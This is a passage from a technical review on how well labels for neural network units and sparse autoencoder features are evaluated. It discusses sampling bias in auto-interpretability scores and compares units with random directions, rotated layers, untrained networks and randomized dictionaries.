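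The main study compared five labeling methods on 100 units from each of two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Raters saw 180 images per unit, and rating all 1,000 pairs of unit and label cost $2,160. Even the best method, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one of the five designed to explain a unit's whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which rely on large language models, did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the two methods' focus on the images that activate a unit most strongly, which leads to labels that are too specific.

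The winning method may have an advantage because it uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP also contributes to the ratings. With a simple majority vote among the raters, it still scored higher than CLIP-Dissect, but only by a small margin, about 0.12 versus 0.10 on each network. The evidence for low correlations is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the winner's lead.

This way of sampling may work less well for SAE features. The earlier unit, for example, is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and has a label that fits 20. The ten inputs where the label is wrong contribute little to the correlation, because the unit is inactive on them. Even if SigLIP identified all 20 correctly, a sample of 180 would have only about a one-in-six chance of including any of those ten, which is no better than a uniform sample. This is less of a concern for neurons in image networks, which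 are usually not so close to all-or-nothing.

### Are cheap scores good enough?

There is a reasonable case for top-and-random sampling. Paulo and colleagues say that less than 0.01% of the relevant text activates a given SAE feature. If so, 100 random excerpts would have at most a 1% chance of including one that activates the feature, and a score isn't very informative if the feature is never active in the sample. Adding the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly solves this with much less compute than simulating activations on hundreds of random excerpts per feature. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that adding these excerpts introduces bias.

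Rarity and cost are good reasons to include more active inputs than a random sample would contain, but not to treat the resulting score as if it came from a random sample. When the probability of drawing each input is known, as in the crowdsourcing study, correcting the score for this oversampling takes almost no extra work.

Detection, in which a language model decides which excerpts activate a feature, is a partial remedy. Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing labels by testing each on 100 excerpts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that didn't. Labels written only from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive excerpts but worse at recognizing active ones, especially those with weak activations. Testing only on the strongest excerpts would not have revealed this difference.

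But detection can still miss that a label is much too broad, as with the label "the word 'stop'". Suppose a feature is active on 100 of a million excerpts, and its label fits all of these and 1,000 others. Label sensitivity is then only 9%. A test with 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts would include none of those 1,000 about nine times in ten, so the label would usually get a perfect score. Reweighting the results wouldn't help then, because the sample would contain no mistakes to reweight. Paulo and colleagues say the choice of inactive excerpts needs more work.

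The most direct remedy is to choose some test inputs because they fit the label, as Huang and colleagues did. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring label specificity on real inputs and label sensitivity on generated ones, then combining the two into an F1 score. Adding such inputs seems affordable even for large dictionaries. Detection with Llama 70B costs about 0.6 cents per feature for 100 excerpts, so scoring 20 more would add about a tenth of a cent, plus the cost of writing them.

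Scores based on generated inputs can miss labels that are too narrow. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a score that compares a feature's activations on text generated from the label with its activations on ordinary text. The score reaches 1 when the activations on the generated text are much stronger. The label "poodle" could score 1 for a feature that responds to dogs in general, because texts about poodles would activate it strongly and very little ordinary text is about dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues find the same bias toward narrow labels in other tests that use generated inputs, so they recommend pairing such tests with a measure of label specificity.

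A language model asked for examples that fit a label may write only the most typical ones, so it would be useful to add real text that fits the label. One of the scores from Paulo and colleagues already searches for such text. It uses the label as a query and checks whether the closest excerpts activate the feature, at a cost of about $50 per 100,000 features. Its rank correlation with human ratings is only 0.32, so it isn't a good substitute for detection. But its search could find excerpts for detection that seem to fit the label without activating the feature, which random sampling almost never finds.

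## Random directions as a baseline for units

A label can fit a unit well even if the unit is nothing special, because almost any mixture of the layer's units might get an equally good label. To check for this, researchers compare units with random directions. They draw a random weight for each unit in the layer, usually from a normal distribution, and rescale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. If $\phi_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, the activation of the random direction $v$ is

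$$v \cdot \phi(x) = \sum_i v_i\, \phi_i(x).$$

A single unit is a mixture in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In a random mixture of 256 units, the largest weight is typically only about 0.19, so no unit dominates. The researchers then collect exemplars for the mixture the same way they do for a unit. If these are as coherent as the unit's exemplars, that coherence is no evidence that the unit is special.

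### Top images judged by eye

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared units with random directions and saw no difference. They used a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which they tested on ImageNet photographs. For a few units and random directions, they showed the held-out images with the highest activations and described what each set of images had in common. One MNIST unit seemed to respond to diagonal straight strokes, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in a layer's activations as a whole, not in individual units.

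Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye. They did not use blind raters, count the coherent rows or compare them with random sets of images. The top images for the "lower left loop" direction were all 2s, which have much more in common than a loop. They also acknowledged that such images show little about how a network behaves on other inputs. But the BERT study later got a similar result with annotators who did not know which sentences were top-ranked.

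### Why almost any direction gives coherent examples

Similar inputs often form clusters, as they do in BERT's final layer, and the points farthest along a direction tend to come from whichever cluster lies farthest in that direction.

Suppose a layer has two units and the probe dataset has 400 sentences, 100 on each of four topics. Each topic's sentences form a cluster, all within a distance of 1 from its center. The centers are (6, 1) for cooking, (1, 5) for football, (−5, 2) for tax law and (−1, −6) for weather. The table shows each center's activation along five directions.

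| Direction | Cooking | Football | Tax law | Weather | Top ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: (1, 0) | 6.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | All cooking |
| Unit 2: (0, 1) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | −6.0 | All football |
| Mixture: (−0.8, 0.6) | −4.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 | −2.8 | All tax law |
| Mixture: (−0.6, −0.8) | −4.4 | −4.6 | 1.4 | 5.4 | All weather |
| Mixture: (0.6, 0.8) | 4.4 | 4.6 | −1.4 | −5.4 | Probably cooking and football |

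A sentence's activation differs from its center's by at most 1, so if one center's activation exceeds every other center's by more than 2, all 100 sentences in its cluster rank above every other sentence. This happens for about two-thirds of all possible directions in this example. The last mixture falls between two clusters, so it would look polysemantic.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how well clusters explain the patterns in BERT. For each top-ranked sentence, they measured its similarity to the other top sentences and to its ten nearest neighbors in the full activation space. If a pattern comes from a cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004) and fits the cluster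 explanation. But both overlaps are small, so the top sentences were usually not just one another's nearest neighbors.

### Rotating a whole layer

Bau and colleagues tested the claim from 2013 with network dissection. If most directions correspond to some concept, replacing all of a layer's units with random directions should change which concepts dissection finds, but not how many. If training aligns concepts with individual units, dissection should find fewer concepts after the replacement.

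They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet and applied a random rotation $Q$ to the activations at each image position. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so the clusters keep their shape and no information is lost. If $f(x)$ is the layer's original output and $g$ is the rest of the network, then

$$g\bigl(Q^{\top} Q f(x)\bigr) = g\bigl(f(x)\bigr),$$

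so a network that undoes the rotation in its next step behaves exactly like the original. Yet dissection found 80% fewer distinct concepts in the rotated channels. Partial rotations, which moved each channel only some of the way toward its random direction, reduced the number gradually.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of concepts fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which started with more. They also retrained the layers above the rotated activations to check whether a network can learn from them. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

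This is strong evidence that the channels of these networks match Broden's concepts better than random directions do, but weaker evidence of how much better. Because of the 0.04 cut-off, a channel whose IoU drops from 0.05 to 0.039 is no longer counted. Bau and colleagues also counted each concept once, however many channels matched it. If the rotated channels tended to match the same few concepts, the concept count would fall further than the number of labeled channels.

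### Why the two methods disagree

Top-activating examples can look equally coherent for two directions that differ greatly over the whole dataset. Suppose there are 100 sentences on each of five topics, and the activations for each topic are spread evenly over an interval of width 2. A cooking unit has activations from 4 to 6 on cooking sentences and from −1 to 1 on all others. A random direction also has activations from 4 to 6 on cooking sentences, but its activations on the other four topics are only slightly lower, centered at 4.4, 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8.

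| | Cooking unit | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking sentences in the top 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cooking sentences in the top 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cooking sentences in the top 100 | 100 | 55 |
| IoU with "cooking", using the top 100 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Someone who read the top ten sentences would label both directions "cooking", but the unit would have a clearly higher overlap score. In a real case that Zhou and colleagues found, the direction that best matched "head" after rotation had top images that looked highly consistent, but a lower IoU over the dataset than the best original channel.

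The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, because the rotated directions' top images also looked worse for most of the five illustrated concepts. Dissection also counts only concepts in Broden, while a person can name anything the images share. Some rotated channels may respond to a definite pattern that Broden lacks, such as a loop at the lower left. Showing the rotated channels' top images to blinded raters would help separate these explanations.

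### The role of the activation function

Rotating a layer preserves its information, so information alone does not explain why training would favor individual units. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, suggest that the reason is the activation function, a non-linear step applied to each unit separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero.

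They asked which changes to a layer's values before this step can be undone after it. That requires an invertible matrix $A$ for which some matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\text{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\text{ReLU}(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

They proved that the only such changes are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. Most rotations don't qualify. For example, ReLU turns the values (1, −1) and (−1, −1) into (1, 0) and (0, 0), which are still different. If we first rotate both by 45 degrees clockwise, they become (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both.

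One experiment changed a layer's values before ReLU in a small image network and then retrained the later layers. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than reordering and rescaling the values did. This is consistent with the retraining result from Zhou and colleagues, who applied their rotation after ReLU, where later layers can undo it.

If ReLU is what makes individual units special, rotation should matter less where there is no activation function. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by applying network dissection to three networks trained on ImageNet:

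| Network | Activation function on the output of each block | Interpretable units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fewer |
| ResNet-50, modified | None | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | More |

The two ResNets are the best comparison, since ConvNeXt differs from them in other ways too. The networks without the activation function also had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, as we would expect if their units were no better than random directions. The result is only suggestive because it comes from three networks, but it is a good reason to check where a unit is in a network before labeling it.

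The layers of a language model read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. No activation function acts on these numbers individually, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* argues that there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with single entries in the list. The case for labeling individual neurons inside a layer is stronger because each neuron has an activation function.

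### Directions that do better than units

Random directions are a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.06, positive or negative, with any given concept's direction. A unit can easily exceed that and still match the concept poorly. Several studies have therefore compared units with directions chosen to fit the data.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, clustered images by their activations in an early layer of a ResNet-50 and used the center of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by the average visual similarity of its top five images, using a measure that agreed moderately well with human judgments in early layers. The 256 cluster directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons.

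If the cluster explanation is right, directions that point straight at a cluster have an advantage on this measure, because their top images will probably come from that cluster. But Klindt and colleagues also tested how well a direction's top images predict which of two other images activates it more, including images with less extreme activations, and the cluster directions still did better than neurons. Their advantage was largest when similarity was judged by average color and smaller when it was judged by the kind of object shown, which is closer to what most labels describe.

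In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. For each direction, they showed 22 people two series of images, one ordered by position along the direction and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, people were more accurate on average for principal components than for neurons.

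Dey and colleagues also report that 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, while 2,782 neurons are needed to explain as much. This is weak evidence about concepts, because principal components are by definition the directions that explain the most variance. In most layers, removing the leading components also reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons, which is better evidence that the network uses those components. Still, the user study measures whether people can follow a change along a direction, and a direction could pass that test without having a single accurate label.

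*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared 150 SAE features per layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with the residual stream's individual entries, random directions, principal components and independent components (directions chosen to be statistically independent). The SAE features had much higher auto-interpretability scores in early layers, but were comparable to independent components in layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer. These were top-and-random scores, which often fail to show when a label is too broad.

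An earlier post about the same model, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, found that learned features also beat every baseline inside a layer, where neurons have an activation function. It concluded that concepts are "only weakly anchored to the neuron basis". *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found that 4% of SAE features were each explained well by a single neuron, another 4% were explained by two to ten neurons, and the other 92% were spread over many neurons. But it also found that neurons still have a special status, based on kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur.

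More recent work is more favorable to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons inside a layer give as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used the neurons to trace how a model reaches its output. This is consistent with the higher label scores for SAE features, because a computation can run through a small number of neurons even if each is hard to describe in a few words.

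### What a failed comparison means

If a unit does no better than random directions, researchers have no reason to single it out as the place where the network stores a concept, but the network may still represent that concept. In the rotation experiment, every concept that the original AlexNet channels detected is still present after the rotation, along a known mixture of the rotated channels, and a retrained network is almost as accurate. Dissection misses most of these concepts because it checks only one channel at a time.

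The same thing happens in trained networks that nobody has rotated. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes a feature in Pythia-70M that is active mainly on apostrophes. Removing it makes the model less likely to predict the "s" that often follows. The entry of the residual stream that best represents apostrophes has different meanings at different levels of activation. Someone who labeled only individual entries could easily conclude that the model has no clear representation of apostrophes.

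## Untrained networks and random dictionaries as baselines

Random directions still come from a trained network, so they can't show how much training contributed to a label. To test this, researchers can label units in a network with random weights. They can also apply a random dictionary, an SAE with part of it fixed at random values, to an ordinary trained network. If labels for a random network score as well as labels for a trained one, the score is no evidence that the trained network learned anything. If a random dictionary does as well as a trained one, the score is no evidence that the SAE found the network's own concepts.

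Bau and colleagues dissected an untrained AlexNet as a baseline, using the same steps as for the trained ones, so any large difference in the number or kind of detectors must come from training. Rotating a trained layer is a different test, because the layer keeps everything it has learned. Even an untrained network will probably get some labels, since a random filter can respond more strongly to one color than to another. When La Rosa and colleagues ran their search on untrained vision networks, they got lists of colors.

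This baseline is even more important for language models. Their input tokens are often whole words, which, unlike single pixels, carry enough meaning to label before the network processes them.

### Random language models with good labels

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model, which differ in their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model) and in the rest of their weights.

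| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Re-randomized | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting values | Pythia's own starting values |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Learned |

The two re-randomized versions use weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the learned weights. This keeps the weights at a realistic scale, unlike those in the step-0 version.

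They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing, which tests whether a model can use the label to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. On standard measures of SAE reconstruction, the random networks were also generally closer to the trained network than to the control.

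The result held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the dictionary size. They also trained some very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only four features active at a time. These reconstructed activations much worse than the standard SAEs but had similar auto-interpretability scores. The scores are sensitive to some failures, since they fell sharply in later layers when an SAE was trained on only a million tokens.

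The noise control suggests that the three random networks score well because they preserve token identity. In these networks, a token has the same embedding every time it occurs. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what is there, so every occurrence of "papers" probably stays recognizable through many random layers. In the control, the embedding changes at every occurrence, which removes the link to the text, and scores fall to near chance. This also rules out that the labeling procedure gives high scores to any input.

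An SAE can have more than enough features to represent each token separately. The SAEs here have 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so the one for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 features, while the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAE for Pythia-70M has only 32,768 features, which might help explain why the smallest random networks scored relatively low. But dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because varying it in Pythia-160M barely changed the comparison between trained and random networks.

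### Single tokens and abstract features

Heap and colleagues presented a few randomly chosen features from each version of Pythia-6.9B. One feature in the step-0 network is most active on the word "papers", in passages about sandpaper, vehicle documents and essays. Another is most active on "trainers". Its label first mentions people who train others, but the examples also include simulators for medical training and a pair of running shoes. A feature in a re-randomized network is most active on the token "lat", which occurs in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov".

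The exemplars for such features share only a token, but the language model that writes the label can describe a shared meaning that they don't have. For a feature most active on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", it generated a label about people or entities with authority over something.

To measure how much a feature depends on one token, Heap and colleagues used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

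Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its exemplars, that falls on token $t$. $H$ is 0 if the feature is active only on "papers", and 3 (with base-2 logarithms) if its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens.

In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features respond to more abstract concepts. Entropy in the random networks was mostly lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had consistently high entropy, so a high value can mean either that a feature is abstract or that it is active on an arbitrary collection of tokens.

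Entropy is therefore most useful alongside the auto-interpretability score. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. Some features in the trained network had both high entropy and high scores, meaning they were active on many different tokens and a label could still predict where they were active. This is good evidence that training produced a difference that the average score does not show.

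Entropy can still be misleading for individual features. One feature in the trained network is most active on "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority". Its entropy is close to zero, but it depends on context if it stays inactive on "child development". A feature that responds to several spellings of one word has a higher entropy but is no more abstract. The measure also uses only the feature's exemplars, so it leaves out weaker activations.

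### Where trained networks score higher

Other comparisons showed a clearer difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues report that auto-interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one well in work by Bricken and colleagues. Heap and colleagues saw the same tendency in their smallest Pythia models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also cite earlier work on chess, where researchers using SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because its meaningful pieces, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be.

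Besides using models of different sizes, the two language studies applied their SAEs in different places. Bricken and colleagues used the neurons inside a layer, and Heap and colleagues used the residual stream. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward directly, which gives a random network an advantage that it lacks inside a layer. Comparing both locations in the same random networks would show how much this matters.

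Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) respond most directly to Heap and colleagues in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on one layer of Pythia-1B, using both the trained model and its untrained step-0 version. The SAEs from the trained model had only a slightly higher auto-interpretability score, and both sets scored far above a baseline that labeled individual entries of the residual stream.

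The test itself may partly explain the small difference. The judge classified 14 excerpts per feature as active or inactive, and the score was the share it got right. Ten of the excerpts were chosen at random, so they were nearly always inactive. A judge that called every excerpt inactive would score about 71%, which leaves little room for one SAE to do better than another.

Tests based on known concepts separated the two models much more clearly. One test, sparse probing, picks the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a given profession, and trains a simple classifier on that feature alone. The trained model's SAEs did much better on this test and on another that switches off a few features to remove an unwanted association, such as the link between gender and profession. On these tests, the random model's SAEs did about as well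 as single entries of its residual stream, or worse.

These results need careful interpretation because the random network also contains less information to find. A classifier that used the whole residual stream was right 94% of the time in the trained model and 84% in the random one. The 84% is still high, probably because the words in a text reveal a lot about its topic even if the network does nothing useful with them. The random model scored higher on another test, which measures whether switching off one concept's features leaves other concepts intact. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that result because the random model's classifiers were less accurate to begin with.

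### What a label in a random network can mean

The label "papers" fairly describes the exemplars of the step-0 feature, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network has learned anything about papers. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that SAEs might be accurately describing a random network's simple computation, which preserves or amplifies the structure of its input.

They illustrate the first possibility with a short derivation. Suppose the input is a sum of a few concept directions plus some noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists how strongly each concept is present. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ gives

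$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same, so the output is still a sparse mixture of the same concepts. An SAE could learn the new directions much as it would have learned the old ones.

Real networks also have non-linear steps, so the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network that included one. An SAE needed only slightly more active features to reconstruct the output when the input was plain noise than when it was a sparse mixture. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity themselves. Apparent sparsity alone wouldn't give a feature a good label, since a label has to predict which text activates the feature. Heap and colleagues leave open which process matters more in language models.

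Heap and colleagues titled an early version of their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title describes a problem with the scores, which fits the evidence better. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

How much the result matters depends on what the label is for. Someone filtering text for the word "trainers" doesn't need the feature to come from a trained network. But the average score is almost no evidence that the model distinguishes sports coaches from sports shoes, because a feature that responds to both can score well. A better test would compare the feature's activation on sentences with each meaning, then repeat the comparison in a random network.

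### Randomizing the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, whose weights determine when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

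- **Frozen decoder:** each feature keeps a random direction throughout training, and the encoder learns freely.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

In the main experiment, each SAE had 73,728 features and read the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12. About 160 features were active on each token. The table gives results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs.

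| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

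To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 randomly chosen features per SAE, using up to 15 of each feature's strongest examples. It then scored each label by detection, using the label to judge which of 100 excerpts activated the feature (50 did and 50 didn't). The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

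When the abstract says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, it is comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. Its interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, and its probing figure comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per SAE, real differences in the remaining comparisons may have gone undetected.

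Some of the close results also reflect the test more than the SAEs. The editing score averages two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. Every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53 at the other two layers, so hardly any editing seems to have worked there. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

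Probing scores also fall in a narrow range. Karvonen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B when the classifier uses a single entry of the residual stream and no SAE. The soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder add almost nothing to that baseline, and even the trained SAE adds only 0.07. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that correlate with a given concept by chance.

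The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for labels, because a label describes when a feature is active and the encoder determines that. Each frozen-encoder feature is in effect a random direction with a learned threshold, and these features got much worse labels than trained ones. The two decoder baselines randomize what a feature adds to the reconstruction, but the encoder can still learn which text should activate it, so a good label in those SAEs is much less surprising.

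### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds restrictive, but it leaves a good deal of room. If $d_0$ is the random starting direction and $d$ the final one, both of length 1, then at the limit

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1 at right angles to $d_0$. Training can choose $u$ freely. If $u$ points along a concept's direction, the feature's cosine similarity with that concept is 0.6. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically reach only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen feature can be nearly 30 times as closely aligned with the concept as chance would make it.

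Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen SAE almost certainly can't represent a given concept. They calculate that the chance that any of its 73,728 features can reach the concept's direction exactly is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. This matters only if a feature must match a concept's direction exactly to represent it, and a cosine similarity of 0.6 could be enough for many purposes.

Tightening the limit shows more clearly how much the learned part matters. The last row is for a frozen decoder that starts from the same kind of random directions as the soft-frozen decoders.

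| Lowest allowed cosine similarity | Length of the learned part, at most | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing scores barely change between 0.80 and 0.95. But when the last 0.31 of learned direction disappears, explained variance drops by 0.26 and the editing score falls most of the way to 0.5, so both seem to depend heavily on a small learned part. Probing accuracy doesn't depend on it at all, which is another reason to doubt that we can learn much about the directions from probing.

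The researchers chose 0.8 because of how ordinary SAEs train. In one run, after 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance while most of its directions were still close to where they had started. By the end, it explained 86%. The researchers suggest that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction through small adjustments to random directions. That may be true, but the result still isn't random, because small adjustments can contain much of what the SAE has learned.

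Auto-interpretability scores at 0.90 and 0.95 would make the comparison more informative about labels. The soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.88 is weak evidence that random features can get good labels, and better evidence that the score changes little when a feature's direction changes a lot.

### A test with known directions

Researchers don't know which directions a real model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active at a time.

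When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, learned a feature with cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps exactly the 20 strongest features on every input, found 99.9% of the directions.

In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found between 7% and 9%. They found almost only the most common ones. If the same happens in language models, an SAE could reconstruct activations well while missing most of the rare concepts.

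It is unclear how closely the artificial data resembles a real model. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that its directions occur independently, and they expect realistic correlations to make the task harder. But the artificial data is also about three times as crowded, with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions compared with 160 in Gemma's 2,304. Korznikov and colleagues got a similar ranking on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. TopK's success didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions came about as close to the fully trained SAE as those of other types did.

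### Scores based on annotated concepts

The choice of score can determine whether a random dictionary looks worse than a trained one. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on features from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of birds annotated with 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and everyday photographs annotated with the objects in them. Their main check compared trained SAEs on CLIP against two baselines, random activations and an SAE with random weights.

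One of their own scores finds the feature that best matches each annotated concept and measures the match with F1. Another version allows up to three features per concept. Both dropped clearly for the untrained SAE and for random activations. Existing scores were less reliable:

| Score | What it measures | Untrained SAE compared with trained ones |
|---|---|---|
| Concept matching (F1) | Agreement between features and annotations | Clearly lower |
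| TAPAScore | Response to changing one concept in an image | Near zero |
| MonoSemanticity (MS) | Similarity of the images that strongly activate a feature | Little change |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | How well features predict annotated concepts | Little change for birds, lower for everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together | Higher |

We would expect this result for MS, because the top-activating images for almost any direction, even a random one, tend to be similar. CKNNA measures how well the original arrangement of images is preserved. Random weights can preserve that arrangement well without separating any concepts, so a high CKNNA value is not evidence that a label would fit.

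Even concept matching needs a baseline, because a larger SAE can appear more interpretable merely by having more features that might match a concept by chance. For untrained SAEs, the matching score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

A feature can also match an annotation because it responds to something that often appears alongside the concept. The four images that most strongly activated one feature matched to "sports ball" all involved tennis, but one showed no ball. TAPAScore tests for this with pairs of images that differ in a single concept. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of birds, for example with a plain or a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes with one kind of object removed. They then checked whether the features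 matched to a concept switched on when the concept was added and off when it was removed.

For each pair, the response is 1 if the matched features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the average response to added concepts minus the average response to removed ones. Random features switch on about as often as they switch off, so their responses cancel and the score is near zero.

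Even trained features matched to concepts that should have stayed the same switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday scenes. For everyday scenes, SAEs with higher matching scores did not generally have higher TAPAScores, and the relationship was negative when each concept was matched to one feature. A good match with annotations therefore can't replace the test on edited images.

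An SAE with random weights is an easier baseline to beat than those of Korznikov and colleagues, which train much of the SAE. The check also used only a trained image model, so it doesn't address the question Heap and colleagues raised about random networks. Running the same edited images through an untrained image model, with an SAE trained on its activations, would show how many of these responses depend on what the image model has learned.

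## How the choice of illustrative examples overstates labels

Most readers encounter unit labels through a few showcase units, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, each shown with a handful of inputs that activate it. Researchers choose which units to show, which inputs to show for each, and how to divide the range of activations into groups. Any of these choices can make labels in general look better than they are, even if every example is real.

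### Which units readers see

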